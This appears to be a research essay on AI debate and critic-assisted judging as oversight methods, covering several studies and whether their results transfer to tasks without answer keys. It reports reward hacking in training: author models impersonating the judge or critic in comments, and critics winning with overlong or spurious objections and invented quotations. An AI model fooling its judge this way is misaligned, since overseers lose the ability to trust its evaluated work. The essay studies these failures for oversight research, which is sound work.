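The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class wrote a solution, with its reasoning hidden. The same model, given different instructions, then wrote a short critique of the visible solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and judged eight times whether the final answer was correct. If the judge accepted the solution six times, the author earned 0.75 points and the critic earned 0.25. Reinforcement learning updated the model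 in both roles, while the judge stayed frozen.

The researchers compared this with training on the same judge without a critic. In both cases they used the answer key only for measurement. They also trained a third version directly on the key to show roughly how much the model could learn from perfect rewards.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
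| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic therefore recovered (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of what the model lost by training on a judge instead of the key. This estimate is rough, partly because only one run trained on the key. The share would be about 66% if the true peak for training on the key were at the lower end of its 95% interval (75.9%), and about 23% if the true peak for debate were at the lower end of its own interval (73.7%).

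Comparing peak accuracies understates how much the critic helped in practice, because finding the peak requires the key. Without a critic, accuracy rose and then fell while the judge's reward kept rising, so a developer who could see only the reward would have continued training and ended up with a worse model. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge's verdicts continued to agree with the key for much longer.

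The key also helped the researchers find what had gone wrong. The author model had begun to impersonate the judge or the critic in comments within its solutions. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Testing on held-out problems would not have revealed that the trained model was fooling the judge. The reward rose on those problems too, because a trick that fools the judge on one problem usually works on the next. The gap in reward between training and held-out problems was smaller when the reward came from the judge than when it came from the answer key. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the ability to fool a judge carries over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does.

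The two methods are harder to compare because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, to keep the training stable, and used only half of each batch to train the author model to write solutions. A model that learns more slowly may also take longer to learn to fool the judge. Judge-only training at the same slow rate, continued for long enough, would show how much of the protection comes from the critic.

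The judge was also not much weaker than the model it judged. It could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems itself, while the author model started slightly below that and peaked at 74.7%. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, its verdicts deteriorated faster. Letting the author model reply to the critique brought the weakened judge's accuracy nearly up to that of the ordinary judge with a single critique. Rebuttals made no difference with the ordinary judge, so their value may depend on the judge.

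### Why the critic needed a word limit

The critic earned points only when the judge rejected a solution, whether or not the solution was right. In early runs without a length limit, its critiques became much longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge tended to believe whoever wrote more. The researchers then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them. They think that without a restriction like this, debate training will by default teach models to exploit the judge.

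Telling the critic to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions didn't solve the problem. It often confirmed them early in training but rarely did by the end, when it behaved the same as a critic told to argue against every solution. Some of its late objections identified steps the solution had skipped, while others were quibbles about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Against the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and put its claims in bold and capital letters.

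A 150-word limit is also too short to explain some mistakes. In a separate test, the researchers trained critics on the answer key. The critics could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but they learned only slowly to convince the judge of the truth. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too erratic for the critics to learn from.

Judging final answers also made the critic's job harder. A real flaw in the reasoning did not show whether the answer was right, so the judge might still have to solve the problem itself. Elasky and colleagues had the same difficulty in pilot debates on mathematics, where nonsensical steps often led to correct answers. This happened even with olympiad problems published in the previous few months, so memorized answers are an unlikely explanation.

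### Selecting solutions instead of training

Training runs are expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment looked for a cheaper way to imitate them. For each task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker judge, usually Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the probability that each solution was right. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the author model submitted the solution the judge liked best out of *n* random draws. For a solution ranked *r* from the bottom among *N*, the probability of being chosen is

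$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

With 50 solutions and ten draws, the solution the judge rates highest is chosen about 18% of the time. Increasing the number of draws, *n*, imitates longer training because it gives more weight to solutions the judge rates highly. The critic can be strengthened in the same way, by favoring the critiques that most lower the judge's estimate.

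The study's 28 tasks were programming problems checked by hidden tests, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles checked against stored grids, and theorems checked by Lean. On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone raised the judge's approval but lowered true accuracy, much as in the DeepMind study. On the puzzles, the same selection method raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a critic reduced or removed the harm on the programming problems and the theorems. Adding a rebuttal helped further on the programming problems and the puzzles but lowered accuracy on the theorems.

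Strengthening the critic made almost no difference to average accuracy, though the intervals were too wide to rule out a small benefit, especially with only ten programming problems. The "unstrengthened" critic also had an advantage, because each solution's score was averaged over many critiques. A follow-up analysis posted under the study found that this averaging had a large effect, so using a single critique per solution might help less.

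One of the published critiques shows why it is useful to read what persuades a judge. The program had to compute the average number of random moves a token needs to visit every point of a star-shaped network with *N* arms of length *M*, starting from the center. It used a formula that fitted the one example it had checked. For two arms of length 1, the formula gives 6. One critique included a calculation that also gave 6, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. Another critique gave 4 as the correct number, and the judge's estimate dropped to zero.

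Arcadia Alignment presents the second critique as a successful counterexample, and the formula does fail on that input. But the correct number is 5, because the first move reaches one end and reaching the other takes four more on average. The judge reached the right verdict from a false calculation, and the answer key counts this as a success.

### What separates the outcomes

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent training experiment that also used mathematics and a weaker judge. Its author model also became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and exploitation of the judge increased. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how capable the other experiment's author model was at the start. It could already solve most of the easier problems and was nearly as good at judging solutions, and the experimenters had to handicap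 it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens.

An honest critic can win only when a solution is wrong, so it can win at most five cases if 95 of 100 solutions are correct, and at most 30 if 70 are correct. To win more, it has to attack correct solutions. Harder problems therefore give a critic more to gain from honest work, though the DeepMind critic also exploited the judge until the word limit stopped it. The two experiments also differed in their models, problems and training methods, so comparing them can't show how much each difference contributed.

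The effect of fooling a judge also depends on which model does it. Suppose a critic's harsh objections lead a judge to accept only 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. The judge makes many errors, but correct solutions still earn more reward on average, so the author model can keep improving. If the author model learns to fool the judge, wrong solutions earn the reward and accuracy falls. A study can therefore find that answers improve while judgments get worse, so readers need to know which it measured.

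The results conflict on whether the critic needs training. In Arcadia Alignment's experiments, an ordinary critic following instructions provided nearly all the benefit. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, training with a frozen critic worked no better than training with the judge alone, and the researchers concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the author model. One possible reason for the difference is that choosing among ten solutions puts far less pressure on a critic than thousands of training steps, during which the author model can learn what a fixed critic misses. Another is that Arcadia averaged over many critiques. Repeating DeepMind's training with several critiques per solution from a frozen critic would help distinguish between these explanations.

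## When results carry over to tasks that have no answer key

Nobody needs an assisted judge to find out whether a program passes its tests. Developers want help with work such as research plans and safety assessments, for which no tests exist. McAleese and colleagues were looking for a method for open-ended tasks without a known right answer, and chose code partly because it is easier there to tell whether a reported problem is real. To apply results from code and mathematics to open-ended work, one has to argue roughly like this:

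1. Assistance makes judges more accurate on tasks that have an answer key.
2. The way it helps does not depend on the task being checkable.
3. Judges, critics and errors are similar enough on tasks that have no key.
4. Therefore, assistance makes judges more accurate on those tasks too.

Assistance helps only some of the time even on checkable tasks, which weakens the argument that its benefits carry over to tasks without an answer key. Debate beat consultancy in only three of the five pairings in the May 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues, and CriticGPT's developers found no significant gain when people had to pick the correct program. At most, a conditional claim carries over, that a critic helps if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what it says. Elasky and colleagues advise developers to measure the critic's advantage over the judge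 on their own tasks before relying on debate, but this requires labeled answers, which tasks without a key lack. Developers can then only read transcripts to see whether the judge is checking.

### CriticGPT on answers rated "flawless"

The best reason to expect results to carry over is that a critique breaks a large judgment into smaller ones. A reviewer asked whether a 20-page research plan is sound may not know where to start. If a critic reports that the treatment and control groups would receive different instructions, the reviewer can check this by comparing two paragraphs. Elasky and colleagues suggest that debate could expose a hidden causal assumption in a proposal, a confound in an experiment or a contradiction between sections of a text. They call this a hypothesis that their experiments do not test.

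McAleese and colleagues used a version of CriticGPT, which had trained mainly on code, to critique a large part of ChatGPT's training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless". Most of the tasks did not involve code. The model wrote one critique of each answer, and when it reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, they said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the answers that the first had called flawless.

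The 24% is a share of the answers that the critic flagged, while the 6% comes from a second rating of "flawless" answers in general, so the two figures don't show that the critic quadrupled the number of faults people found. Suppose there are 1,000 such answers and the critic flags 250. Contractors would downgrade 24% of those, or 60 answers. Second readers without a critic would downgrade 6% of all 1,000, which is also 60. The critic would then have saved people from rereading 750 answers, but it would not have increased the number of faults found. If it flagged 500 answers, contractors would downgrade 120 at the same 24% rate.

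The contractors could also see the critique, so some may have lowered a rating because they believed a false criticism. CriticGPT often reported problems in code that didn't exist, and these answers had no key for checking its objections.

A cleaner experiment would randomly assign each answer, flagged or unflagged, to a reviewer with or without the critique. The downgrade rate for flagged answers reviewed without the critique would show how much of the 24% comes from the critic selecting weak answers. Experts who had not seen the critiques could then judge which downgrades were justified.

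I still count the result as modest evidence for transfer. People accepted about a quarter of the critic's reports on material that was mostly unlike its training data, which would be surprising if the critic had learned only to recognize Python bugs.

### When nobody can run the counterexample

If a critic says that a program fails on an empty list, the judge can check by running it on one. Checking a claim that the effect in a research plan will disappear in larger models may require carrying out the research. The objection about different instructions falls in between, since careful reading can settle it. Critics can therefore still raise checkable objections on a task without an answer key, and the benefit of a critic may depend on how many of its objections the judge can check.

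A sound objection also proves less about a research plan than about a program. One failing input is enough to show that a program is wrong, but almost every research plan has real faults, and the judge has to decide whether they matter. A critic that wins whenever the judge rejects the plan could therefore mislead the judge while saying only true things.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that when a task is broken into parts, experts may still disagree about even a small part. One example is how relevant an experiment is to a model's safety when the experiment used a different model that was deliberately built to misbehave. According to the paper, breaking the task down is still useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole.

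Judgments of the separate parts are also hard to combine. Suppose ten studies each halve the odds that a new model is secretly working against its developers. If the studies are independent, together they cut the odds by a factor of about 1,000. If all ten rest on the same false assumption, they may not cut the odds at all. A judge could therefore evaluate each study correctly and still reach a badly overconfident conclusion.

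In a 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained a model through debate on mathematics. They say the most critical open question is whether the benefits transfer to domains without verifiable truth. They warn that a model judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones in those domains.

In one side experiment, the researchers instructed the author model to give wrong answers, then trained it as usual to win the judge's approval. Accuracy started much lower than without the instruction but reached a similar peak, and the model came to ignore the instruction. The researchers think solving the problem correctly was an easier way to win approval than defending a wrong answer. On a research plan, writing persuasively may be easier than being right, so the same training could make the model worse.

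Results on mathematics may understate debate's value in one respect, though. The judge in Kenton and colleagues' study had to rule on the final answer, which can be right even if the reasoning is flawed. If the question is whether an argument is sound, a single serious flaw can be enough to show that it isn't.

### Whether critics, judges and errors are similar

Elasky and colleagues observe that current training has made models excel at tasks where a program can verify the answer, while areas such as creative writing and experiment design lag behind. A critic may therefore be unusually good at code. Suppose it classifies 85% of programs correctly and a human judge classifies 65% correctly. If the judge adopts the critic's verdicts, the judge gains 20 percentage points. If the critic is right about only 68% of research plans and the judge is still right about 65%, the gain is three points.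 With a model judge, the critic's lead may shrink less, because the judge's own accuracy probably falls too.

Some direct evidence comes from critics trained on one subject and tested on another. *RefCritic* (2025) trained critics on mathematics and tested them on programming problems and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. With the stronger of two base models, the trained critic raised the success rate on programming by 3.1 points, to 54.1%, compared with a 1.4-point gain from an untrained critic. On one measure of GPQA performance, the trained critic raised the score by 0.6 points, while an untrained critic lowered it by one point. The paper describes the gains outside mathematics as considerable but smaller than those within it.

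*CritICL* (2026) gave models critiques of earlier mistakes as examples. Models averaged 59.7 on mathematics when the critiques came from mathematics and 58.4 when they came from GPQA. The paper suggests that some faults, such as missing constraints and skipped steps, occur in both subjects, while others, such as misapplied formulas, are more specific. In *Critique-Coder* (2025), training a model to critique code raised its scores on logic puzzles by an average of 6.1 points. These results are encouraging, but they measure how well models solve problems, not how well a separate judge evaluates the solutions. All the subjects also have answer keys, so the results show transfer from one checkable task to another.

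The kinds of errors judges make can differ even between checkable tasks. Elasky and colleagues found that judges erred on grid puzzles mostly by adopting the author model's way of looking at the puzzle, and on programs mostly by taking shortcuts. A critic that reduces one kind of error may therefore not reduce the other.

Adjustments to a judge's confidence may not carry over either. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) studied whether an adjustment to a model judge's confidence in one domain would also improve its calibration in another. The difference in the judge's accuracy between the two domains poorly predicted whether it would. Several judges seemed well calibrated when the researchers pooled the domains, but pooling can hide large errors within a single domain.

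The most relevant experiment with human judges used claims with known answers but no code to run. Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life and supersonic aviation. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the pair of statements. The share of judges choosing the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy.

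Debate can therefore help people who have no program to run, but their final accuracy is still low. The percentages imply 92 judges, which gives a 95% interval of about 47% to 67%, so the judges may have ended up no more accurate than if they had guessed. Results for model judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

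After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a different statement on the same topic. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after. The paper describes this as a benefit that transfers, but its test gives a p-value of 1.0, so the result is not evidence of transfer.

An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), likewise found that people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after debate than after consultancy. In both studies, people judged factual claims that someone could have looked up, which is different from judging whether a research plan is worth funding.

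### The "safetywashing" objection

A more general criticism is that researchers running oversight experiments measure how capable models are and call it safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 standard tests into a single capability score, using the weighted combination that varied most between models, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. This score had a rank correlation of 0.78 with results on GPQA and 0.89 with results on QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories. Both datasets are common in oversight research. The capability tests had an average correlation of only 0.68 with one another.

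Ren and colleagues conclude that many oversight methods are repackaged ways of getting better answers to questions. Their argument applies at least as strongly to mathematics, since two of the 12 benchmarks that define their capability score are in mathematics.

Uplift, the gain in a judge's score from assistance, is a different quantity from the raw score. Suppose three judges score 50%, 65% and 80% alone, and 62%, 72% and 82% with a critic. Both sets of scores rise with the judges' capability, but the uplift falls from 12 points for the weakest judge to 2 for the strongest. We therefore can't predict from a correlation between raw scores and capability whether uplift will rise or fall as judges become more capable.

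*Safetywashing* makes a similar distinction about the Brier score, which measures how good a model's probability estimates are. Across language models, the score has a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, so it is a misleading way to compare the calibration of different models. But the paper accepts that the score may isolate calibration when researchers compare several techniques on one model. Comparing the same judge with and without assistance is a comparison of this second kind.

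I find this reply convincing but incomplete, because uplift can still come from capability. If a lab replaces its critic with a stronger model and the judge improves, the gain comes from ordinary progress in AI. Elasky and colleagues could not separate the critic's lead over the judge from broader differences between their models. To learn whether debate itself is useful, an experimenter has to keep the models fixed and change only the procedure. Repeating this with several generations of models would show whether the uplift grows or shrinks as the author models improve. If it grows, special research on oversight might be unnecessary.

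### Waiting for the outcome

Some tasks have no answer key when the judge decides but get one later. For example, researchers could ask judges, with and without a critic, to predict whether a proposed experiment will work, then run the experiment and score the predictions.

*Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this with explanations instead of critiques. In one part of the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro forecast how 72 planned changes would affect models that predict the results of laboratory tests on chemicals. It received a description of the change, either alone, with an explanation written for that case, or with an explanation written for a closely related case. The average forecast error was 0.0206 with the description alone, 0.0204 with the matching explanation and 0.0202 with the explanation for a related case.

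The explanations made the forecasts more consistent. When the model forecast the same case twice, the two forecasts differed by 65% less with the matching explanation and 59% less with the other. An experimenter who measured only consistency would have thought both kinds of explanation helped. A smaller DeepSeek model also became more consistent, but its average error rose from 0.0182 to 0.0202.

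A plausible explanation for the null result is that DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote both the explanations and the forecasts, so the explanations may have told it nothing new. In a separate test, explanations that the researchers wrote about a known mechanism reduced the error by 2.6 percentage points, so the method can detect useful help. A study of critics could adapt the control that used explanations from related cases. If a critique of a different plan helps as much as a critique of the plan being judged, the judge is probably benefiting from a general reminder to be careful.

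Nobody learns which rejections were mistakes unless the rejected plans are carried out too. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) did this with 415 small experiments that AI agents had proposed after reading recent papers. The agents ranked their proposals and forecast whether each result would pass a threshold. Other agents then attempted every experiment, including those ranked last. The forecasts beat a simple base rate but were not measurably better than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the proposals, so the agents' extra reading and searching had no clear benefit.

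Kanke's study also shows how a later outcome can be a faulty answer key. Four of the proposals on one paper tested nearly the same hypothesis, and all three model reviewers rated all four results as supporting it. The three proposals that had set the threshold at five percentage points passed, but the fourth, which had set it at eight, failed. A judge who had correctly expected the effect would be marked wrong on the fourth.

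Using past events avoids the wait, but a model may have read about the outcome instead of predicting it, as *Programming Prescience* (2026) notes. *Future-as-Label* (2026) removes everything published after the forecast date from the model's input, but this does not remove what the model learned in training. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* therefore suggests using research projects completed after the model's training data ends.

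Even without leaks, a judge can be right for poor reasons. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a system that outperformed human experts at predicting which research ideas would work, but the paper could not rule out that the system relied on superficial features.

### Matched tasks and withheld keys

Some judgments never get a clear outcome, so expert opinion is the best available answer key for them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* recommends using tasks that are easy for experts to judge but hard for non-experts. An experimenter could match these tasks to checkable ones on which unaided judges are about equally accurate, then compare how much the same critic improves the judges' accuracy on each set. The two sets should also match in the length of the work and the critic's own accuracy.

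The comparison has to allow for errors in the experts' verdicts, which shrink the measured uplift just as errors in a test suite do. If a key mislabels a random share $e$ of the good answers and the same share of the bad ones, the measured uplift is $1 - 2e$ times the true uplift. Suppose the true uplift is ten points on both kinds of task. The measured uplift would be 9.6 points with a test suite that is wrong 2% of the time, but six points with experts who are wrong 20% of the time. More than a third of the benefit would seem to have disappeared, even though all of it carried over. Having two experts grade each item helps to estimate $e$, because how often they agree depends on their error rates. Two experts with independent 20% error rates would agree 68% of the time.

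Experts can also share a mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove that they are right. Kanke cites work in which experts rated AI-generated research ideas as more novel than human ones, but the AI ideas lost their advantage once researchers carried them out.

The experimenter can also withhold answer keys by domain. They might have keys for code, mathematics, medicine and law, but use only the first two to choose the critic, its instructions and any limit on the length of its critiques. They write down the uplift they expect in medicine and law, then use those keys once to check the prediction. The gap between the predicted and measured uplift, for example eight points against two, indicates how far to trust such predictions. *RefCritic* comes closest to this, since its critics were trained only on mathematics, but it did not score a separate judge.

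Every domain in such a test has an answer key, and these domains may differ systematically from those without one. The experimenter can partly address this by making the same task harder to check for some judges, letting them only read the programs while others can also run them. All the judges would receive the same critiques. Suppose the critic raises accuracy by 12 points for judges who can run the code and by three for those who can't. Most of its benefit would then depend on running the code, and a developer should expect it to help much less with judging a research plan, which can't be run.
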